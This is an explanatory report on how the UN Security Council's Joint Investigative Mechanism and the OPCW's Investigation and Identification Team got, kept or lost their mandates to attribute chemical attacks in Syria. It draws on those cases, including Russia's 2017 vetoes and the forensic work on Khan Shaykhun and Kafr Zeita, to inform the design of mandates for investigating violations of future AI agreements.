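# Standing and renewable mandates for investigations that name treaty violators, and the choice for AI agreements

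## What an attribution investigation is and who can order one

The UN Security Council's investigation into who was behind chemical attacks in Syria ended in November 2017, when Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. In June 2018, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to create a successor, which had no renewal date. It published its fifth report in January 2026.

Both were attribution investigations, meaning official inquiries that identify who carried out a prohibited act and not only whether it happened. Each needed a mandate, the legal authority that creates an investigation and sets its tasks, powers and duration. The two bodies investigated the same kind of crime in the same war, but they differed in who gave them their mandate and what had to happen for it to continue. Governments that want an agreement on artificial intelligence, and want someone to establish who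 has broken it, will have to choose between the same two kinds of mandate.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements it. Syria joined the convention under international pressure in 2013, after a nerve agent attack on a rebel-held suburb of Damascus.

### From an attack to a conviction

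Establishing that an attack happened, identifying who did it, deciding that a state broke the treaty, and convicting a person are four separate acts. Different bodies carry them out, often years apart. The attacks on Ltamenah, a town north of Hama that rebels held in March 2017, have led to all of them except a conviction.

The OPCW's Director-General formed the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) in April 2014 to determine whether anyone had used, or had probably used, chemical weapons in Syria. The FFM does not name who used them. It established that chemical attacks took place at Ltamenah on 24, 25 and 30 March 2017, and covered them in two reports, of November 2017 and June 2018.

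The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which grew out of the June 2018 vote, was responsible for identifying the attacker. Its first report, in April 2020, named the Syrian Arab Air Force. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the IIT's findings on three attacks. An Su-22 aircraft from Shayrat airbase dropped a sarin bomb on the south of the town on 24 March, affecting at least 16 people, and an Su-22 from the same base dropped another on 30 March, affecting at least 60. On 25 March a helicopter from Hama airbase dropped a cylinder through the roof of the hospital, where it released chlorine and affected at least 30. The evidence included the mix of substances in the sarin samples, which matched the production route of Syria's own programme, and the IIT knew of nobody else who made sarin that way. It could not determine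 who in the chain of command had given the orders.

The IIT reached these conclusions on "reasonable grounds", meaning that it had enough reliable information for "an ordinarily prudent person" to believe that someone was involved. The Trench notes that the phrase follows the article on arrest warrants in the International Criminal Court's statute. This suggests that the standard is high enough to justify an arrest but too low for a conviction.

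An IIT report is also not a ruling that Syria broke the treaty. In the team's fifth report, the OPCW (2026) states that the IIT has no authority to make final findings of non-compliance or to assign individual criminal responsibility. The OPCW separates factual findings (this unit dropped that cylinder) from legal ones (the act was wrongful, and certain consequences follow), and limits the IIT to the factual ones.

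Governments took the legal step in two stages. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. In October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of this. In April 2021 the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a seat, adopted the decision *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (OPCW, 2021). The members condemned the three attacks without reinvestigating them, keeping the IIT's own wording, including "reasonable grounds". They also inferred that if Syria had used these weapons in 2017, it could not have declared and destroyed all of them as it was bound to do. They suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office. The organisation had never before suspended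 a member's rights, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021).

A finding of noncompliance is a decision by governments about another government, and they can lift its consequences when circumstances change. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and in July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, though the IIT's account of who bombed Ltamenah did not change. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, 19 of the 26 issues that the Secretariat had raised about Syria's declaration were still unresolved at the end of June.

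Only a court can convict a person, and as of November 2026 no court had yet convicted anyone for the Ltamenah attacks. In 2016 the UN General Assembly created a separate body, the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), to collect evidence and prepare files for prosecutors. The IIIM's *Advancing Accountability for Chemical Weapons Crimes* (2025) describes a casefile in progress on the sarin attacks of March and April 2017 in Hama and Idlib governorates. The Ltamenah attacks fall within that area and period. IIIM staff draw on the work of the FFM and the IIT but build the file to the higher standard of international criminal law.

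Syria's new authorities have begun arresting chemical weapons suspects. Al-Bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026) reports that a Syrian diplomat disclosed 18 arrests in May 2026. In July the interior ministry said it had arrested a colonel whom it accuses of supervising the manufacture of about 20 sarin bombs for attacks in 2013 and 2017, according to Justice Info's *Syria says arrested Assad-era officer specialising in chemical weapons*.

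A Damascus court did sentence Assad to death in absentia that August (Abdulghany 2026, *A Verdict with No Public Record*). But the case arose from events in Daraa governorate in 2011, according to the monitoring group SNHR (2026), and those events came before the chemical attacks. Trials for chemical weapons use were still to come when Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, urged Syrian prosecutors to charge people only over a specific incident and with evidence.

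The IIT may take up only incidents that the FFM has already confirmed as use or likely use. The Trench points out that this put the Ghouta attack of August 2013, the deadliest of the war, outside the IIT's reach, because the FFM did not yet exist and Syria had not yet joined the treaty. The order of these steps matters when designing a mandate, because a government that wanted to stop attribution could target the FFM instead of the IIT.

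### The bodies that decide, and how they vote

The Security Council has fifteen members. A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain.

No state has a veto at the OPCW. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* creates three organs:

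- The Conference of the States Parties is the principal organ. All members belong to it, with one vote each, and it normally meets once a year. It looks for consensus first, and the chair must hold off any vote on substance for 24 hours while members try to reach one. If they fail, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.
- The Executive Council has 41 members, whom the Conference elects for two-year terms under a regional formula. It supervises the Secretariat and takes up cases of non-compliance first. On substance it needs two-thirds of all its members, which comes to 28.
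- The Technical Secretariat consists of the Director-General, the inspectors and the other staff. It carries out verification, and its staff may not take instructions from any government. The FFM and the IIT both sit here.

The two voting rules look similar but treat abstentions differently. In the Executive Council, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. When the Council acted on Ltamenah in July 2020, 29 members voted in favour, 3 against, and 9 abstained, so the decision passed with one vote more than the minimum. The Conference does not count abstentions. It passed the April 2021 suspension with 87 in favour, 15 against and 34 abstaining. Those 87 were 85 percent of the members that voted yes or no, but only 64 percent of those that took part, so the motion would have failed if abstentions had counted as votes against.

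### Three sources of a mandate

An investigation can get its mandate from the text of a treaty, a decision of the treaty's members, or a resolution of a political body outside the treaty. For each source, the table shows who must act to start the investigation, who must act to end it, and what happens if nobody can agree. A Security Council resolution has two rows because the answers depend on whether it has an end date.

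| Source of the mandate | Example | To start the work | To end the work | If nobody can agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty text | CWC challenge inspection | One member asks | 31 of 41 Council members stop the inspection; only an amendment removes the power | The inspection goes ahead |
| Decision of the treaty's members | IIT | Two-thirds of members present and voting | The same majority, in a new decision | The investigation continues |
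| Security Council resolution with an end date | The Council's 2015–2017 Syria investigation | Nine votes and no veto | Nobody needs to act | The investigation stops |
| Security Council resolution with no end date | None for attribution in Syria | Nine votes and no veto | Nine votes and no veto | The investigation continues |

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one CWC member can demand on another's territory. It checks compliance and is not an attribution investigation as such, but it is the convention's clearest example of drafters deciding in advance what happens in a deadlock. According to the OPCW's guide *Executive Council*, the Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarter majority, so the inspection goes ahead if the vote is evenly split.

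The General Assembly, like the Security Council, is an outside body that can give a mandate, but no state can veto its decisions. It created the IIIM in December 2016, while the Security Council's own Syria investigation was still running. The FFM doesn't fit neatly under any of the three sources because the head of the Secretariat set it up.

### The default rule

The last column of the table gives the default rule, which determines what happens to an investigation if the deciding body cannot agree. This rule gets less attention than the stated duration but probably deserves at least as much. Political bodies often fail to agree, especially about investigations that are about to accuse a member or a member's ally. Whoever prefers the default can then get it by refusing every proposal.

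The Security Council is the clearest example of how an end date determines whether a veto can end an investigation or keep it going. If the investigation has an end date, any permanent member can end it by vetoing the renewal. Without one, the investigation continues unless the Council passes a resolution to close it, and any permanent member can block that resolution with what lawyers call the reverse veto.

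The same reversal happens at the OPCW, though there it takes a bloc of states. In April 2021, 102 members voted yes or no, so 35 of them could have blocked any decision. If the IIT had needed renewal that day, 35 votes against would have ended it, but because it did not, the same number could have defeated a motion to shut it down.

This is also why duration alone can mislead. For investigators, a one-year mandate that renews automatically unless two-thirds of the members vote to stop it is safer than a five-year mandate that lapses unless two-thirds vote to extend it.

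Syria's suspension worked the same way. The members decided in 2021 that it would last until the Director-General reported that Syria had done everything the Council had asked. It needed no renewal vote and stayed in force for five years. To lift it before Syria had met that condition, the members had to adopt a new decision. In the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference gave the Council the power to decide, and the Council used that power the following July.

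A favourable default keeps an investigation going, but it does not get investigators into the country. Assad's government never cooperated with the IIT. The team first received full access to Syria from the government that succeeded his, while preparing its January 2026 report.

### Standing mandates and treaty text

A mandate is standing if it has no expiry date, and entrenched if it is written into the treaty text, so that removing it takes an amendment. These are separate properties, though people often use "standing" and "permanent" to mean "written into the treaty". Challenge inspections are both standing and entrenched, the IIT is standing but not entrenched, and the Security Council's Syria investigation was neither.

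The mandate of the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) is a single paragraph of *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), in which the Conference told the Secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. The paragraph gives no end date, and the treaty doesn't mention any such team. The members relied instead on general powers in Article VIII, under which the Conference may take decisions on any matter within the convention's scope and must review compliance, and the Secretariat carries out verification. Opponents of the decision have questioned ever since whether those powers extend to naming a perpetrator. Writing the team into the treaty would have avoided that dispute and prevented an ordinary vote from closing the team. Two-thirds of the members voting at any session of the Conference could close the IIT,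 but the same majority could not abolish challenge inspections, because those are in the treaty.

The IIT's mandate has no expiry date, but it is narrow. It covers only incidents in Syria that the FFM has confirmed and on which the earlier Security Council investigation had not reported. For an attack anywhere else, the 2018 decision lets the Director-General offer experts to help identify those responsible. A member investigating a possible attack on its own territory must first ask for them, which a government that had gassed its own citizens would be unlikely to do.

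## The Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015 to 2017

By mid-2015 the FFM had reported that someone was repeatedly using chlorine as a weapon in Syria, but no international body had the authority to find out who. Russia and the United States jointly proposed such a body, and the UN Security Council unanimously created it on 7 August. *Resolution 2235 (2015)* required the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", the individuals, groups or governments behind chemical attacks in Syria. Its mandate was for one year, and the Council could extend it.

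### How the JIM worked

Like the IIT after it, the JIM could take up only incidents that the FFM had already confirmed. If its investigators came across evidence of another attack, they had to pass it to the FFM. This kept the two jobs separate, but it was slow. Mustard shells hit the village of Umm Hawsh in September 2016. The FFM's report reached the Council the following May, and the JIM began its investigation three weeks later, more than eight months after the attack.

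A three-member panel led the JIM. In 2017 its head was Edmond Mulet, a Guatemalan diplomat with the rank of Assistant Secretary-General, and his deputies were Judy Cheng-Hopkins and Stefan Mogl. The investigators worked in The Hague and the political staff in New York.

The panel's first report, in early 2016, set out three levels of evidence: overwhelming, substantial and sufficient. The lowest level, "sufficient", meant credible and reliable evidence that a party was involved. The panel applied that level in 2017, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017). It also wanted independent sources to corroborate every significant element, and it checked for circular reporting, where several accounts come from a single source.

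Resolution 2235 obliged Syria to give the JIM full access to places, people and materials. The JIM had no judicial powers to enforce this, but Syria let it in. Investigators went to Damascus in August and September 2017 and to Shayrat airbase in October, and they received copies of flight logs and interviewed a pilot. Mulet told the Council that Syria had cooperated fully, according to the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2017), the official record of its meeting of 7 November. However, Syria never handed over the results of an internal inquiry it had announced in October 2016. Still, Assad's government gave the IIT nothing comparable, which is a point in favour of a Security Council mandate.

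### The 2016 renewal

The JIM first blamed the Syrian government in August 2016, as its first term was running out, and did so again in October. The Council extended the JIM's mandate to 18 November while members negotiated. On 17 November they unanimously adopted resolution 2319, which added a year.

The visible concession in the renewal was more attention to armed groups. The Council encouraged the JIM to engage with states in the region (UN News, *Security Council extends the mandate of joint UN-OPCW body on chemical weapons*, 2016) and to exchange information with the UN's counter-terrorism bodies. A year later Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, complained that the JIM had neglected its duty under that renewal to investigate the use of chemical weapons by non-state actors.

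The delay probably did more damage than the new wording. Uruguay's representative said that the JIM could not operate for six months and that many experienced staff had left, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. So the investigators lost about half of their second year, even though every member had voted for the renewal.

### Six findings

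The JIM named a responsible party in six cases, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute lists in *Chemical and biological security threats*. Four of these findings appeared in the JIM's 2016 reports and the other two in its seventh report, of 26 October 2017.

| Place | Date | Chemical | Party the JIM held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes | 21 April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
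| Sarmin | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Qmenas | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Marea | 21 August 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State (ISIL) |
| Umm Hawsh | 15–16 September 2016 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State (ISIL) |
| Khan Shaykhun | 4 April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government |

In the three chlorine cases, the JIM concluded that government helicopters had dropped the devices. Russia later singled out the Sarmin finding as implausible because it required a barrel bomb to fall from a great height into a ventilation shaft hardly wider than the bomb. Nebenzia said the JIM itself had called this unlikely.

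The Umm Hawsh case was simpler. The mustard shells had a range of one to two kilometres and came from the east or south-east. The Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) had captured the village two weeks before, and ISIL fighters held positions 600 to 800 metres to its east. The nearest government troops were apparently almost nine kilometres away. Only ISIL and the SDF were close enough to fire the shells, and the SDF would have had to shell a village they held from the direction of ISIL's lines. ISIL had also used mustard before, at Marea.

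### The evidence on Khan Shaykhun

Sarin killed about 100 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in Idlib governorate, on the morning of 4 April 2017. At least 200 more survived acute exposure. Three days later the United States struck Shayrat airbase, saying that the attacking aircraft had flown from there. The JIM was therefore investigating an attack for which the United States had already punished Syria, whose ally Russia was, like the United States, a permanent member of the Security Council.

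The investigators started with eight scenarios, including some that governments had proposed. Only two could explain the sarin. Either an aircraft had dropped a bomb, or somebody had set off a sarin-filled device on the road to frame the Syrian government.

The best evidence against the government came from chemical analysis of the sarin. It was binary sarin, made by mixing components that include methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF). OPCW staff had taken samples of Syria's DF in 2014, when they removed its declared stockpile for destruction. The JIM had a laboratory compare five of these with samples from in and around the crater where the sarin was released. The laboratory looked for matching impurities, because by-products from each stage of manufacture carry over into the next and can show the method and ingredients used to make a chemical.

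All five stockpile samples and the Khan Shaykhun samples contained an impurity known as PF6. The laboratory found that PF6 forms when the manufacturer uses hydrogen fluoride to make DF, but not when it uses another common ingredient. Long storage does not produce PF6, and distillation does not remove it. Hydrogen fluoride is dangerous to handle, so its use suggested that the DF was made in a chemical plant. Two of the five stockpile samples also contained phosphorus oxychloride. Sarin made from DF with that impurity contains two more types of by-product, and the Khan Shaykhun samples contained both.

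The JIM concluded that the DF used to make the sarin had very probably come from Syria's stockpile. It added that this did not establish who had released the sarin. Somebody could in principle have stolen the DF, so the investigators also needed evidence of how the sarin had reached the town.

Part of that came from the crater, which was about a metre and a half wide and half a metre deep. Three specialist institutes and two explosives experts studied photographs and video of it. They found that a heavy object with only a small explosive charge had most likely hit the road at high speed. A device on the ground would have needed the equivalent of about 10 kilograms of TNT, and a blast of that size should have done far more damage to the surroundings. A metal cabinet three to five metres away had no significant holes. A piece of bomb casing was also too large and too deeply buried to fit a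 device on the surface. The crater also contained a filler cap of a type that, according to information the JIM received, matched only Syrian chemical bombs. But unidentified people had collected the fragments with no chain of custody, so the JIM gave them less weight.

The evidence about aircraft was weaker. Two witnesses had filmed explosions across the town between 6.42 and 6.52 that morning, with an aircraft audible. Syria's own records showed its aircraft flying at that time, but on missions against other places. The pilot the JIM interviewed said he had come no closer than seven to nine kilometres, while a map from another source showed an aircraft about five kilometres away. A weapons expert thought a bomb could reach the town from those distances, depending on altitude, speed and flight path. Syrian officials weakened their case by giving conflicting accounts. The government had announced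 in April that it bombed the town around midday with conventional weapons, but an air force representative later told the JIM that no Syrian aircraft had attacked it that day.

Mulet admitted that the account was incomplete. The JIM could not establish for certain where the aircraft had taken off or what type it was, and it did not identify anyone in the Syrian government who was responsible.

The evidence also contained irregularities. Hospital records showed 57 patients admitted before the attack, and 42 more at 7 a.m. at a hospital 30 kilometres away. One victim's urine tested positive for a breakdown product of sarin while the blood tested negative, a combination that medical experts called impossible and that the JIM attributed to contamination. Mulet told the Council that his team had scrutinised the irregularities and had found nothing to prove that anyone staged the attack. Yet the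 JIM wrote in its report that it had not investigated the discrepancies in admission times and could not tell whether they reflected staging or bad record-keeping in a crisis. Bad record-keeping seems much more likely, but the JIM left the question open in a report that was certain to face hostile readers.

The attribution looks sound. For it to be wrong, several kinds of evidence would all have to mislead in the same direction. Staging the attack would have required obtaining government DF and faking a bomb crater well enough to fool five sets of specialists.

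### Russia's objections

Russia's main complaint was that nobody had gone to the scene. Its delegate, Vladimir Safronkov, compared this to a trial in which the investigators had never visited the crime scene. He said UN security officials had told Council members in October that they had reached an agreement with the armed groups controlling the area. Before Safronkov spoke, Mulet had told the same meeting that those officials warned of artillery fire and air strikes, and of some remaining risk whatever the groups agreed. The Nusrah Front, which the UN lists as a terrorist organisation, controlled the town. By then someone had also disturbed the crater and filled it with concrete, so a visit would have been of limited use.

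Russia had a better argument about Shayrat. The JIM's team visited the base but took no samples, although according to Safronkov it had the people and equipment to do so. The JIM reasoned that traces of a single bomb would be hard to find on a base of ten square kilometres unless someone could tell the team where to look. A negative result would indeed have meant little. But sampling would presumably have taken little effort, and skipping it gave Russia an easy criticism to repeat for weeks.

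Safronkov also challenged the chain of custody, saying that the FFM had received samples in a third country and could not know that they came from Khan Shaykhun. He distrusted the suppliers too, among them the White Helmets, a rescue organisation in rebel areas that he accused of links to the Nusrah Front. Mulet's briefing gave a good answer, which was that laboratories had found the same marker chemicals in samples from the Syrian government as in those from non-governmental organisations. If opponents of the government had planted the evidence, the government's samples should have looked different.

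Nebenzia also argued that an unguided munition could not leave an aircraft and explode more than five kilometres to the side of its path, which contradicted the JIM's weapons expert. The JIM's report does not include the calculations needed to determine who was right, and the known flight paths remain the weakest part of the case.

The US ambassador, Nikki Haley, asked why Russia had found no flaws in the JIM when it blamed ISIL. Nebenzia answered that he did object to the Umm Hawsh finding, claiming that the only evidence was that ISIL had used mustard before. That was false, because the JIM had also relied on the range and direction of the shells and the positions of the two sides.

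Some governments that were not protecting Syria also had doubts. Kazakhstan's representative found the evidence about the air force "not thoroughly convincing", and Ethiopia's wondered whether the JIM had reached its conclusion too early. Both then voted to keep the JIM going.

### The votes of October and November 2017

The Khan Shaykhun report was due on 26 October and the mandate was due to expire on 17 November. On 24 October the United States asked the Council to vote on a one-year renewal. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, moved to adjourn until 7 November, but the motion failed with 4 votes in favour, 8 against and 3 abstentions. He said members should read and discuss the report before deciding on an extension, and promised that Russia would accept clear proof of guilt. Britain's ambassador, Matthew Rycroft, answered that linking the mandate to the report was itself political.

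The renewal then got 11 votes in favour. Russia and Bolivia voted against, which made it a veto, and China and Kazakhstan abstained.

The dispute over whether to vote before or after the report mattered because a later vote would show whether members accepted its findings as well as whether they wanted an investigator. Egypt's delegate later said he supported the October draft because the Council should keep those two questions separate.

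Two days after the veto, the JIM blamed Syria. Sanders-Zakre noted in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* that Russia had left open the possibility of changing its position once it saw the results. Instead, Russia now demanded substantial reform before any extension.

On 16 November the Council considered two drafts, each extending the JIM's mandate for another year. The American draft asked the JIM to keep to high methodological standards and encouraged it to report any failure to gain access to a site. It also took note of the seventh report "and its conclusions" (UN Security Council, 2017), so Russia could not have voted for the draft without acknowledging a finding it rejected.

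The Russian draft would have sent investigators to Khan Shaykhun and back to Shayrat, and had them submit analytical reports every three months, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Resolutions on Investigative Mechanism in Syria* (2017). Nebenzia said that if investigators could not reach a site, the JIM would have withheld its results until it could investigate fully. This would have let whoever controlled the site of an attack decide when the results were released.

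The meeting began with an argument about which draft to vote on first. Russia wanted its own to go second, lost a procedural vote on the order and withdrew its text. The American draft got 11 votes in favour, but Russia voted against it, vetoing a renewal for the second time. Bolivia also voted against, and China and Egypt abstained. Bolivia then reintroduced the Russian text. The UN Security Council's record of 16 November shows 4 votes in favour (Bolivia, China, Kazakhstan and Russia), 7 against and 4 abstentions. The text was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto, although Nebenzia said the next day that three permanent members had effectively vetoed it.

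Japan made a last attempt on 17 November with a draft that would have extended the JIM for 30 days while the Secretary-General prepared proposals on its structure and methods. Haley pointed out that Russia's draft had contained a nearly identical request. Twelve members voted in favour, including Egypt this time. Russia and Bolivia voted against, and China abstained.

Nebenzia said that no extension was possible without first fixing the JIM's "fundamental shortcomings", according to the UN Security Council's record of 17 November. He also said that the Secretary-General could not write proposals reflecting the views of all members when those views were diametrically opposed. This veto is the hardest to explain as a concern about method, because Japan's draft would have given members a month to discuss the reforms that Russia wanted. The members went into informal consultations at about seven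 that evening but reached no agreement, and the mandate expired that night.

A year earlier, Russia had voted to renew the JIM just after the JIM blamed Syria for three chlorine attacks, so an adverse finding did not have to lead to a veto. The stakes were probably higher this time. The Khan Shaykhun attack had killed far more people and had already led the United States to attack Syria. The sarin had been made with stockpile material, which also suggested that Syria had kept part of an arsenal that Russia had helped arrange to remove.

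The expiry date let Russia end the JIM's work without persuading anyone. Russia found only four votes for its own version of a renewal and would have had little hope of closing an open-ended JIM. With an end date, it only had to keep voting no until midnight on 17 November. The Council had set that date a year in advance, months before the Khan Shaykhun attack, and by chance it fell three weeks after the report. But investigations like these take months, so under annual renewal a damaging report will often come out close to a vote.

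The timing also affected cases that the JIM had not yet reached. Sweden's ambassador counted some 60 alleged attacks that the OPCW was still examining and might have referred to the JIM. The FFM's 2 November report on Ltamenah would have allowed the JIM to start on that case, but the case waited until 2020 for the IIT.

### The drafts of 2018

The Council tried again after a suspected chemical attack on Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. Three days later it voted on rival American and Russian drafts, each of which would have created a United Nations Independent Mechanism of Investigation for one year. Russia vetoed the American draft, which got 12 votes in favour, with Bolivia also voting against and China abstaining. The Russian draft, an earlier version of which had been circulating since January, failed with 6 votes in favour, 7 against and 2 abstentions.

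The two drafts differed mainly over who would name the attacker. The American draft would have left that to the investigators, while the Russian draft would have had them gather evidence for the Council, which would then have decided who was responsible. Russia could then have vetoed individual findings as well as renewals. In June the governments that wanted an attribution body took the question to the OPCW instead.

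## The Investigation and Identification Team, 2018 to 2026

### The special session of June 2018

The plan to move attribution to the OPCW came from a French-led group of 34 countries that wanted to hold users of chemical weapons to account. The group met in Paris on 18 May 2018 and called for a special session of the Conference of the States Parties. Eleven members, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and the United States, sent the formal request at the end of May. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that the request needed the support of a third of the membership and that more than 64 states had backed it by early June.

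Ahmet Üzümcü, then Director-General, was in favour. He called the lack of attribution a "major gap" and said there might be good reasons to clarify the OPCW's own role. Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador to the UN, replied that only an agreement in the Security Council could legitimately create a new attribution body.

Delegates from 152 members met in The Hague on 26 June. Even the agenda went to a vote, which passed by 98 to 9. The United Kingdom had submitted a draft decision with the support of 30 other countries. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment to it. All five failed, each with at most 23 votes in favour and at least 76 against. Russia and China had submitted their own draft but withdrew it in favour of a text from Burundi, which Burundi withdrew without a vote after the British draft passed.

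The British draft passed on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). The opponents included India, South Africa, the Philippines and Uganda as well as Syria's allies. McLeish reports in *Chemical weapons* that another 26 members abstained.

The 82 votes in favor were 77 percent of the votes cast, above the required two-thirds, but the draft would have failed if 18 of the 26 abstainers had voted no. Counting abstentions, 62 percent of the states taking part supported it. In November 2017, the American draft to renew the JIM had failed in the Security Council with the support of 73 percent of members. The OPCW was able to create its attribution body with a smaller share of support because none of its members had a veto.

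### What the decision requires

Paragraph 10 of the decision (C-SS-4/DEC.3) contains the open-ended mandate for Syria. It also requires the Secretariat to report regularly on its investigations to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General "for their consideration". Neither has to approve a report, whereas the Russian draft of that April would have left the verdict to the Security Council.

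The Director-General must also report on progress to every regular session of the Executive Council. Members can criticise the work at each session, as they would in a renewal debate, but it does not stop if they disagree. Another paragraph requires the Secretariat to preserve its evidence and share it with the IIIM, the UN body that prepares files for prosecutors.

In paragraph 19 of the decision, the members looked forward to "universal attribution of all chemical weapons attacks". But for attacks outside Syria, paragraph 20 provides only for expert help that a member can request after a possible attack on its own territory. In March 2026 the Secretariat was still preparing staff and forensic tools for such requests.

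### How the team works

The IIT began work in June 2019, a year after the vote. Its first personnel, including supporting staff, came from 13 countries, according to the OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019). None of the 13 was a permanent member of the Security Council. The team had investigators, analysts and a legal adviser, and answered to the Director-General.

The IIT could not investigate every incident. By then the FFM had confirmed at least 39 incidents of chemical weapons use or likely use since April 2014, and the JIM had already attributed six of them. The IIT picked nine of the remaining 33 to start with, based on the number of casualties, how much information the FFM had gathered, the chance of finding more, and the type of chemical.

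In each case the investigators start from the FFM's findings and list the competing explanations, including the accused government's. They look for evidence that would support or exclude each one. They commission outside experts and send samples to at least two OPCW-approved laboratories, along with control samples to check the laboratories' accuracy. Interpreters sit in on most interviews, and translators later work from the full recording to catch mistakes. The IIT does not pay for help in finding witnesses, and it does not approach people if it believes contact would endanger them.

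The IIT cannot compel anyone to cooperate. The convention obliges members to assist the Secretariat, but Assad's government refused to let the team into Syria, so other people collected most of the physical evidence it examined. The investigators compare this evidence with photographs, video, location data and testimony, and base their conclusions on how consistent it all is. This is sensible when no single item has a perfect chain of custody, but it makes the reports hard for outsiders to check, because the OPCW keeps the witness statements and much of the other material confidential. The IIT applies a "reasonable grounds" standard of proof throughout.

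### The five reports

By January 2026 the IIT had published five reports covering seven attacks. In four of them, it blamed the Syrian government's forces. In three of those four, it linked the helicopter involved to the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit that borrowed aircraft from the air force.

| Report | Attack | Chemical | Party the IIT identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin, chlorine, sarin | Syrian Arab Air Force |
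| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian Arab Air Force helicopter under the Tiger Forces |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian Arab Air Force helicopter under the Tiger Forces |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State (ISIL) |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian Arab Air Force helicopter under the Tiger Forces |

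The attack on Douma killed dozens of people, and the OPCW's reports on it are its most disputed work in Syria. The Marea attack came eleven days after another mustard attack on the same town, and the JIM had attributed that earlier attack to ISIL as well.

The IIT has been slow. It attributed seven attacks in about six and a half years, while the JIM attributed six in a little over two. At the IIT's pace, the incidents left over from 2019 would take roughly another 25 years. Assad's refusal to cooperate probably explains much of the slow pace, since the JIM could visit Damascus and question Syrian officers. The IIT may also have been slow because it has no expiry date and therefore no deadline.

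### Kafr Zeita: the evidence for chlorine

The report on Kafr Zeita shows the method in most detail. In the autumn of 2016, opposition forces were pushing towards Hama, about 30 kilometres south of the town, and its airbase to relieve pressure on their allies in Aleppo. On the evening of 1 October, a chlorine cylinder hit the ground above caves in a valley outside Kafr Zeita. An armed opposition group held the caves, and an underground hospital was about 300 metres away. The gas injured 35 people whom the IIT could name and affected dozens more, but nobody died.

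The FFM did not confirm the attack until January 2022, so it was not among the nine cases on the IIT's first list. The IIT worked on it from March 2024 to December 2025. The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples, and consulted nine outside experts.

The most important object was the cylinder. The FFM had received it in April 2017, six months after the attack, and the OPCW had kept it ever since. Because the OPCW had not held it during those six months, a munitions specialist compared it with photographs and video taken at the site the morning after the attack, and concluded that it was the same cylinder. Stamps on its head showed that a Chinese company had made it in 2001 to hold chlorine.

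The IIT then took 12 new samples to find out whether the cylinder had released chlorine. Rust from inside it contained 2.9 milligrams of chloride per gram. On the outside, rust from the neck contained 1.4 and 1.9 milligrams per gram, but rust from the body contained only 0.2 and 0.3. Rust in rural areas away from the sea normally contains almost no chloride. One would expect this difference between neck and body if chlorine had escaped from the top.

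The yellow paint supported the same conclusion. It was alkyd paint, which contains fatty acids that react with chlorine. The IIT commissioned research to find a measurable product of this reaction, and the researchers identified 9,10-dichlorooctadecanoic acid. Paint at the neck contained 21 times as much of it as paint on the body. However, bleach can produce the same compound, so the paint alone could not rule out a fake.

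Investigators could use the broken brass valve to distinguish chlorine gas from bleach and hydrochloric acid. The broken surface is red-brown in photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack. Brass is an alloy of copper and zinc, and chlorine gas removes zinc from the surface, leaving a layer of red copper. A forensic laboratory found that the inside of the metal was 62 percent copper, while the corroded surface layer was 94 to 96 percent copper. When the laboratory exposed fresh brass to different chemicals, chlorine gas turned it red-brown within 30 minutes, bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid turned it only slightly brown within a day.

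### Kafr Zeita: ruling out a staged attack

Assad's government denied using chemical weapons and argued that an attack on an open valley would have been militarily pointless. The OPCW investigators considered two ways someone could have staged the attack to frame the government.

One was to bring in an empty commercial cylinder and film people pretending to be ill, but the damage to the cylinder makes this hard to believe. Its nose had bulged, which happens when liquefied gas surges forward in a high-speed impact. A ballistics expert thought imitating this with explosives or pressure would have taken great skill, and the FFM had found no traces of explosives. The forgers would also have had to apply several chemicals in the right proportions from neck to body to pass a paint test that the IIT developed years later.

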